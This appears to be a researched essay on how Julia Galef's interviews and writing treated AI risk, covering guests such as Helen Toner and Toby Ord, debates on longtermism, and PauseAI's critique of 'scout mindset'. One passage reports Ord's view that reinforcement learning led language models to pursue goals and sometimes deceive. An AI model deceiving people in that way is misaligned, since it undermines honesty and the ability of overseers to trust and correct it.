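Researchers were arguing at the time about how much data mattered. Rich Sutton had just claimed that the methods that make the best use of computing power work best in the long run. Max Welling replied that data was similarly important, especially for problems that are hard to define. If Sutton was right, a country with plenty of data but few advanced chips would be in a weaker position than comparing data to oil suggests.

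Toner had also lowered her expectations of Baidu a lot, which she called one of her clearest updates. Western journalists often call Baidu "the Google of China", and it runs the main Chinese search engine, but she found that most people used another company's maps and that Baidu had no equivalent of Gmail or Google Docs. She had also heard many stories of poor management.

Mistakes like these can be dangerous. In February 2018 Galef had interviewed the cybersecurity researcher Ben Buchanan about the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparation for an attack. The second country responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. An American government that overestimates China's AI could start the same cycle. It might also persuade its own companies that they don't have time to work on safety.

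Galef questioned Toner hardest about Chinese scientists' views on risk. Toner had found that Western researchers usually had a considered opinion about AI's effects on society, even when they disagreed with her. The Chinese professors she met said AI would simply be a good tool and that they had not really thought about risks. Toner suggested, as one explanation, that people in China learn early that strong opinions about society are dangerous. She also said she had held only about five conversations of any length, and that the professors might have been wary of a foreigner asking strange questions.

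Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk, which Elon Musk and others had made famous, might not have reached China. Toner replied that many of her Western conversations took place before the debate was so widespread. Western researchers who dismissed her concerns often said they were worried about jobs instead, but none of the Chinese professors mentioned jobs. This is a good reply, because Galef's explanation would account for silence about extinction much better than for silence about unemployment. But later events partly support Galef. In 2023, once the debate had become international, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several other prominent Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in a public warning about extreme risks from AI.

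This exchange is typical of Galef's interviews. She asked Toner what had surprised her about Chinese scientists and, later, about American policymakers, which made Toner compare what she found with what she had expected. When Toner offered an explanation, Galef proposed another that fit the same facts.

Galef also said that the US government had not been "agent-y" about AI, meaning it had not planned ahead or acted early. Toner thought this was true on nearly every subject. She described the government as an enormous bureaucracy built on 250-year-old blueprints, and said it was a kind of miracle when it managed to act that way at all. Officials have so little time for each issue that simple versions of ideas, such as the comparison of data to oil, stick in their minds.

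Galef asked whether CSET was more interested in existing technologies, such as drones and deepfakes, or in superintelligence. Toner said CSET worked mainly on what policymakers would find useful. More speculative technology could come into its work, she said, but was "not our bread and butter". The episode was therefore mostly about national security, with little discussion of whether an AI system might escape human control.

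Toner later served on OpenAI's board and became CSET's interim executive director, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she told Wiblin that there was very little agreement in the United States about what its export controls were meant to achieve, partly because "China bad" was one of the few things politicians agreed on. She also rejected the companies' claim that China would supply advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates if American firms did not, saying that China could not make them.

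### Toby Ord on the odds of catastrophe

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord appeared in December 2021, in the second-to-last episode. According to Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), he and Galef discussed what led him to take existential risk more seriously, which risks he thought people overrated or underrated, and how to estimate the probability of such a disaster. The episode's page has no transcript, but Ord had already published his reasoning in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

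Ord uses "the precipice" to mean the period since the first atomic bomb, in which people have been able to destroy their own future but have lacked the wisdom to be sure of avoiding it. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would count as an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a billion people would not if civilization later recovered. Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), recorded five months before Galef's interview, also covers this distinction.

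80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives Ord's overall estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe this century. In his book, he puts the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, the largest for any single cause. He gives engineered pandemics about 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together about 1 in 10,000.

Natural risks are the easiest to estimate because the record is long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82 percent. One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Other species provide a check. A typical mammal species lasts roughly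 a million years, which also implies a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

Nobody has a similar record for AI, so Ord's figure depends on judgment. One way to reach 10 percent is to multiply a 50 percent chance that people build AI more capable than themselves this century by a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. If the chance of losing control were only 5 percent, the total would fall to 2.5 percent, which is still 250 times Ord's estimate for all natural risks. His ranking of AI above asteroids and volcanoes therefore does not need a precise number, but it does depend on the chance of losing control not being close to zero, which critics of AI risk dispute.

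Nobody can directly check the calibration of an estimate of the chance of human extinction, but forecasters can test their predictions of earlier developments, such as when an AI system will pass a certain exam. In August 2018 Galef interviewed the physicist Anthony Aguirre about Metaculus, a website that collects such predictions and measures their accuracy. A good record on these predictions is still weak evidence that someone can judge the chance of extinction.

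The page for Ord's episode also links to an 80,000 Hours interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, which Ord and Galef had mentioned. Shulman argues that ordinary concern for people alive today is enough to justify work on existential risk. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 and a program lowers it by a hundredth of its size, the program saves an expected 550,000 lives in a country of 330 million. A government willing to spend $4 million to prevent one death should be willing to spend $2.2 trillion on the program. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it avoids one of the most disputed parts of the case. But it depends on a believable estimate of the risk and a program that works, and both are hard to find for AI.

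Ord has become more worried about how AI systems behave. According to Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said the risk had gone from speculative to serious because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had led language models to pursue goals and sometimes deceive.

### Small chances and future people

Some critics compare concern about AI with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether he exists. In August 2017, Galef discussed the wager with the philosopher Amanda Askell, who later joined the AI company Anthropic. Askell isn't religious, but she argued that the wager is much harder to refute than most people think. They considered whether people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whether it matters if a risk can be measured, and how to allow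 for the chance of a scam.

Small probabilities can add up, so treating each one as zero can be a mistake. Suppose a city faces 1,000 independent dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it this year. If the mayor ignores each one as too unlikely, she ignores a total risk of about 1 percent. But if she never ignores any danger, anyone can take her money by threatening a large enough disaster. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is far too high to raise this problem with tiny probabilities. Pascal's Wager is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give money or change careers, because the chance that one person's help prevents a catastrophe may be tiny.

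A similar problem came up in April 2017, when Galef asked the philosopher William MacAskill about moral uncertainty, the idea that people should not be too confident in any one moral theory. Some theories hold that certain acts, such as lying, are infinitely bad. If a person gives such a theory even a 1 percent chance of being true and multiplies that chance by infinity, the theory overrules every other. Some limit on extreme stakes therefore seems necessary, but it is hard to choose one that isn't arbitrary.

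In 2016, Galef questioned Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about two basic objections to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. She asked whether speculating about the far future was worthwhile when people are so bad at forecasting, and whether it was rational to prioritize people alive now over people who do not yet exist. In 2018 she returned to the forecasting objection with Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the same institute, and also explored whether people really care if humanity dies out. A common answer to the forecasting objection is that extinction is a special case. Nobody can predict what people will want in the year 3000, but if humanity dies out before then, there will be no people.

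This answer also helps explain a claim Galef discussed with Rob Wiblin in February 2019, that reducing risk helps the future more than speeding up economic growth. If humanity could last another million years, faster growth might bring every later improvement forward by ten years, whereas lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add an expected 10,000 years. The comparison depends on the assumptions that future people count as much as present ones, that their lives will be worth living, and that someone knows how to lower the risk.

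### Minds in machines

Pigliucci, Galef's former co-host, criticized mind uploading, the idea that a person could survive as a computer copy of their brain. He compared consciousness to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate in perfect detail without making any sugar. Supporters reply that thinking is more like arithmetic, where a simulated sum is a real sum. A better simulation would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether a mind is a biological process or a pattern of information.

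In October 2019 Galef interviewed the philosopher Keith Frankish, who defends "illusionism", the theory that subjective experience is a trick of the mind. An illusionist has to explain only why people are so sure they have subjective experience, not how the brain produces it. If the explanation is a certain way of processing information, a machine could in principle have the same conviction. In 2016 Galef and the philosopher Colin Allen had discussed the related question of how anyone could tell whether fish feel pain or only react to damage by reflex.

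These questions matter for how people should treat AI systems, but much less for whether the systems are dangerous. The argument for AI risk requires a machine that plans well and has the wrong goal, and such a machine might not experience anything.

### Who was missing

Five episodes mention AI in their descriptions, but none centered on a critic of the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Toner challenged alarm about China, which is a separate issue. Ord, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Wiblin were all prominent in effective altruism. Toner and Galef had both worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded much of CSET's early work. Galef therefore chose many of these guests from a fairly small circle, though their connections do not make them wrong.

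Galef interviewed people who were skeptical about AI risk, but on other subjects. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for years against Yudkowsky's view that one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He came on the show in May 2015 to explain his theory that most human behavior is "signaling", or showing off one's good qualities. The economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky in 2017 that AI would not destroy the world before 2030. Galef interviewed him three times in these years, about parenting, education and immigration. Pigliucci could have argued the skeptical side, but he had left the show.

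Galef partly made up for this by raising objections herself, as she did with Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg. But an interviewer who raises an objection and then moves on challenges a guest less than an opponent who has spent years defending it. She went further on other subjects, debating effective altruism's approach to poverty with the economist Angus Deaton, one of its critics, and interviewing three guests with different views on whether Uber and Lyft exploit their drivers. She did not make a similar episode about AI in these years, although superintelligence had been one of the first subjects of her Open Philanthropy project.

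## What has she said about AI risk, and has she changed how people argue about it?

When speaking for herself, Galef has treated AI risk as a serious question on which reasonable people disagree. In the interviews where she mentions it, she doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or say when she expects superintelligent AI. In her earliest remark on the subject, in the 2011 Straw Vulcan talk, she only warned that hunches about AI tend to come from fiction.

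### Her own statements

She said a little more in 2017, when she described her Open Philanthropy project to Wiblin. She included the prospects for superintelligent AI among the questions on which thoughtful, well-informed people have different models of the world, and contrasted these with the question of whether astrology is real. So she thought both sides of the AI debate deserved a hearing, but she did not say which side she found more convincing.

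Wiblin also asked Galef what might change the direction of her career. She said she might switch to working on one global catastrophic risk if she came to think it was "imminent and likely". This suggests that in 2017 no single risk met both conditions for her. She didn't name a risk, so we can't tell how close AI came. A risk can also be serious without being imminent or likely. Ord ranks AI above every other threat, though his estimate of 1 in 10 over a century is arguably neither. Galef stayed with her own work because she thought better reasoning among influential people would help in many possible futures, though she admitted that the connection to any particular benefit was indirect.

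AI risk comes up only once in *Interview: Julia Galef*, which the economics blogger Noah Smith published on Noahpinion around the time her book came out in 2021. When Smith asked what she would do next, she said that before Covid she had been trying out ways to hold productive debates about AI risk, philanthropy, housing reform and other issues that divided people she knew. She hoped to return to this and find better methods for groups to reach the truth. She described AI risk as a disagreement she wanted to understand, as she had when she talked to Wiblin four years earlier.

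She also told Smith that she rarely forms a confident opinion about policy because it takes her a long time to investigate a topic properly. When he asked about her past misjudgments, she described February 2020, when smart friends were worried about Covid but she thought a pandemic that disrupted the whole world was very unlikely. She had no good reason for thinking so, and later blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will continue as usual. The same bias could lead people to dismiss AI risk, though Galef did not make that connection, and one case would not establish it. A fair test would also count the times when smart friends worried and nothing happened.

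Galef seems to have made no well-known statement on AI risk since 2021, although she may have commented on social media or in private. This is a little at odds with advice she gave Hoffman. She said some people never form opinions because they are afraid of being wrong. She thought they would do better to form the best opinion they could with limited time and information, say how sure they were, and expect to revise it. Giving a rough, provisional probability of AI catastrophe would follow that advice. She may have an estimate and keep it to herself, since a host who wants both sides to speak freely has a reason not to take a side.

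Galef's guests and her advisory role at OpenAI are no substitute for a statement of her own views. She told Wiblin that when she criticized a government program online, readers assumed she was a libertarian, and a sentence denying it hardly changed their minds. She thought this was not entirely irrational, because such critics are more often libertarians. Similarly, someone who knows that she co-founded CFAR may guess that she is worried about AI, but that guess is based on what people in her position tend to think, which is much weaker evidence than a statement from her.

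### Finding the root of a disagreement

Galef has said much more about how people should argue over questions like AI risk than about the risk itself. Vox's *Julia Galef on how to argue better and change your mind more* (2017), the notes to her interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, credits her with the Update Project, which mapped out arguments so that people could disagree more clearly. Klein said that the usual ways of improving debate can have their own pitfalls.

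She told Wiblin she hoped that in five years her dinners would have exposed about a hundred people in venture capital, technology, government and the media to the best arguments on both sides of the dozen most important issues for the future. They would have revised some of their views and begun to act on them. These people would influence where money and public attention went. By her account, Open Philanthropy's leadership mainly wanted influential people to engage with questions close to effective altruism and to pick up habits such as asking what would change their minds. She agreed that the work was partly outreach and said it was far from a randomized trial. Nobody appears to have measured whether the dinners made the guests' beliefs more accurate.

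Wiblin doubted that looking for cruxes would often work. People build their judgment from thousands of experiences, he said, and a disagreement may come from many small differences in how they see the world. Many arguments about AI fit this description. Two people who have read the same papers may still differ in how much they trust long chains of reasoning, how quickly they expect companies to fix their mistakes, and how often they think past warnings of disaster came true.

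Galef answered that a crux can be useful even if it doesn't reverse anyone's conclusion. Suppose a woman puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. She thinks there is an even chance that current methods for controlling AI will keep working as systems improve. If they do, she puts the risk at 2 percent, and if they don't, at 18 percent. Someone who convinced her that the methods would keep working would lower her estimate to 2 percent. She might still support safety research, but both of them would know which evidence to look for next. Wiblin's problem remains, because some disagreements have no factor this important.

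### What she thought effective altruists got wrong

Galef told Wiblin she was a fan of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, but thought some of their members trusted explicit reasoning too much. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on well-being, sometimes recommends things that feel wrong. She admired people who did not reject such a conclusion just because it was counterintuitive. But she thought the discomfort was also evidence, and a reason to look for a mistake in the theory.

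Her example was a utilitarian who might decide that breaking a promise would do more good. Galef had seen a little of this and had more often heard people endorse it as a principle, although she suspected that effective altruists were more honest than average. She recommended *Integrity for Consequentialists*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which she thought offered a better version of utilitarianism. She did not know exactly how Christiano had reached his view, but thought people could find such improvements if they took their discomfort seriously.

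The argument for AI risk is also a chain of explicit reasoning with a conclusion many people find strange, so Galef's criticism could apply to it, though she did not apply it there. If she had, that would have been a reason to recheck each step of the argument, and people who find the conclusion absurd would have had to check their reaction too.

She was less sure about her second criticism, that effective altruism might be growing too fast. A political movement should recruit widely because it needs votes and money, which anyone can provide, while a scientific community has to be more selective because it needs high standards of discussion. Effective altruism was somewhere in between, and she did not know how fast it ought to grow. People who want to slow AI down now face a similar choice, because a campaign for a law needs far more supporters than a research field does.

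### Popularizing older ideas

Galef did not invent most of the habits she recommends, and does not claim to have. She told Hoffman that scout and soldier were her metaphors for what cognitive scientists call accuracy-motivated and directionally motivated cognition. Her favorite summary of the second comes from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who said that people ask "Can I believe this?" about what they want to believe and "Must I believe this?" about what they don't want to believe. Rationalists were practicing calibration and updating long before her book, and Yudkowsky compared arguments to soldiers in a 2007 essay on politics. In 2017 Galef told Wiblin that looking for cruxes was fairly distinctive of effective altruists and rationalists.

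Her contribution was a pair of words that people could remember and use without reading the research. She was already known for explaining things well. In 2011, ten years before the book, the LessWrong post *Communicating rationality to the public* called her Straw Vulcan talk the best introduction to rationality for a general audience that the post's author had seen. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* says the best rationalists were good "retailers of knowledge", a description that fits Galef well, though the essay is about rationalists in general and also says they can look like amateurs rediscovering what academics already know.

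Galef's term "scout mindset" has reached debates about AI. Wiblin's summary of a later interview with MacAskill covers effective altruism "in the age of AGI", meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It lists scout mindset as part of the effective altruist way of thinking, along with "scope sensitivity" (caring more about a problem when it affects more people). Wiblin uses Galef's term as ordinary vocabulary, which suggests he expects readers to know it, but this doesn't show that the idea changed anyone's conclusion about AI.

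Other apparent examples of her influence are weaker. In the EA Forum post *My AI vibes are shifting*, the writer lowers a rough estimate of the chance of an AI disaster from 5 percent to about 1 percent, invites disagreement and admits writing the post in about half an hour. Under Bayes' rule, a change that large requires evidence that is about five times as likely to appear if no disaster is coming than if one is. The writer doesn't calculate this and presents the numbers as a feeling. Galef recommends this kind of public updating, but people on these forums were doing it before 2021. Unless a writer credits her, it is hard to distinguish her influence from that of the community she learned from.

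Vox's *The book that changed how I think about thinking* (2021), the interview with Matthews, credits her in its title with a change in how to think, but it does not say that the book changed anyone's mind about AI.

### Do AI campaigns need soldiers?

The best evidence that Galef's terms affect what people do about AI comes from Holly Elmore, a campaigner who thinks the effect has been harmful. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, wants an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, she writes that effective altruists and rationalists often refused to join her protests because they wanted to be scouts and not soldiers, a reference to Galef's book. She says some of them believed AI could destroy the world but were afraid of being photographed next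 to a sign that lacked nuance.

Elmore answers that an army makes maps in order to fight, and that a good scout whose commander ignores her report insists on being heard. Elmore says she developed her plans as a scout, organizes protests as an officer and attends them as a soldier, and that this has improved her map. She compares protesters to the bed nets that protect people from malaria. Researchers should look for problems before they hand out the nets, she argues, but a net that hesitated would be useless.

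Smith had raised a similar point with Galef, asking what purpose scouts and soldiers share, since they are on the same side in a real army. She replied that he was taking the metaphor too far, because her scout and soldier have no common goal. Her reply works as a defense of the book, because her soldier is someone who protects a belief from evidence, and a person can march, chant and lobby without doing that. Her own examples include animal welfare campaigners. Someone who stays home for fear of holding a simple sign has misunderstood her. Elmore partly agrees, since she blames the way people "have chosen to interpret the book". But when careful readers misunderstand a metaphor in the same way, it has a practical flaw, even if its author can explain it.

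The two still seem to disagree about whether persuasion is risky. Elmore thinks people greatly exaggerate the danger that repeating a trusted group's message will damage their judgment, and offers herself as an example. This is weak evidence, because soldier mindset is mostly unconscious and a person with it would probably also report thinking clearly. Galef raised a different danger with Hoffman, which is that people who overstate their confidence make an idea seem more plausible than the evidence justifies and so harm the group's reasoning. Elmore could be right that her own judgment is unharmed and still have this effect on her audience.

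A commenter on *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything* made the stronger objection that Elmore treats more time for safety research as an obvious good, while people who have studied the question just as carefully may think a pause would do harm. A common worry is that the most careful developers would stop while others caught up. These critics think Elmore may be fighting for the wrong thing, or in a way that makes success less likely, but they do not object to fighting in general. The commenter did not claim that a pause was wrong, and conceded that many people reject PauseAI only because they find it embarrassing.

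The argument goes wrong in its comparison to bed nets. Randomized trials had shown that nets save children's lives before charities distributed them in huge numbers, and nobody has comparable evidence for an AI pause. Unlike nets, protesters can also notice that a plan is failing, so a campaign that asks its members to act like nets gives up something valuable.

Elmore has a good reply to people who say a pause will never happen. She argues that the campaign can be worthwhile even without a treaty, because shifting public opinion also helps safety measures that fall short of a pause. She thinks many critics are really worried about losing their reputation with AI companies and access to them. Some probably are, but that is no answer to critics who think a pause would be harmful.

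Galef's view of persuasion partly supports Elmore. When Smith asked whether soldiers would always beat scouts in public debate, she said it depended on the audience. Soldiers have the advantage with the many people who want entertainment or confirmation of what they already think. Scouts do better with a discerning or skeptical audience, because they can repair the weak points in their case and admit the ones that remain. Her example was Charles Darwin, who spent years on facts that seemed to contradict natural selection, such as peacock feathers and sterile ants. Within ten years of *On the Origin of Species*, she said, he had won over most scientists.

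The example is more complicated than she suggests. Many of those scientists accepted evolution but continued to doubt natural selection, the part of the theory that Darwin had defended most carefully. Darwin also had help from the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who argued for evolution so fiercely that people called him "Darwin's bulldog". Huxley is a good model for an AI campaigner because he fought hard in public while admitting his own doubts about natural selection.

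Campaigners also need motivation. A commenter on Smith's interview, recalling how discouraging mathematical research was, said most people find it easier to fool themselves about the odds than to work hard on a long shot. Galef admitted to Hoffman that a little honesty can make the problem worse. A founder who learns that her company may fail, but still wrongly believes that failure would be unbearable, may never start it. Galef's solution is to correct the second belief too. A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone can't do that, because if she is right, failure really would be terrible. She has to compare campaigning with doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves the danger at least as great, a small chance of success can be reason enough to try, and she doesn't have to pretend it is large.

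### Open minds and a shared conclusion

Critics also charge that rationalists praise open-mindedness while nearly all agreeing that AI is extremely dangerous. The same commenter on Smith's interview made the general point that many people value a community of intelligent, well-meaning members but would lose their place in it if they publicly questioned certain beliefs. The commenter added that finding new friends and colleagues is much harder than it sounds. If worry about AI has become such a belief among rationalists, individual members may reason well and still never hear the best objections.

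Their estimates vary widely. *My AI vibes are shifting* puts the risk at about 1 percent and does not favor a push to slow AI in the next two years, though it still calls AI a very serious issue. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course. A commenter on *Conversation among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor* expects superintelligence to arrive later than many others do, and worries that the movement will lose credibility if its early warnings prove wrong. The commenter says only a few people state this view publicly, and wishes someone more prominent would do so while also supporting the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The comment suggests that some kinds of dissent are scarce among the community's best-known members.

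People who reason well about the same evidence should often reach similar conclusions, so agreement is not in itself a sign of bias. It is stronger evidence when they reached those conclusions independently. Suppose a newcomer starts with even odds that AI is a grave danger, and that a careful person is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If three careful people say so independently, her odds should rise to eight to one, or about 89 percent, but if two of them are repeating the first, her odds should rise only to two to one, or about 67 percent. Rationalists read the same essays and often defer to the same experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. The public warning that Yao and other Chinese scientists joined in 2023 adds useful evidence because it came from well outside the community, though the signers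 had probably heard some of the same arguments.

Members can check themselves with the conformity test, which Galef described to Smith and which resembles Obama's trick with his advisers. A LessWrong reader could imagine Yudkowsky saying he had only been playing devil's advocate about the danger of AI. If her worry disappeared, she would learn that she had been relying on him more than on the arguments. That might be reasonable if she had good grounds to trust his judgment, but she should then stop counting her own opinion as independent support for his.

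Galef told Hoffman that disliking a group can distort judgment as much as belonging to one. People who hate the technology industry have a motive to believe that its products do harm, so some of them may accept claims about AI risk too easily. People who find rationalists irritating have a similar motive to believe that rationalists are wrong about AI.
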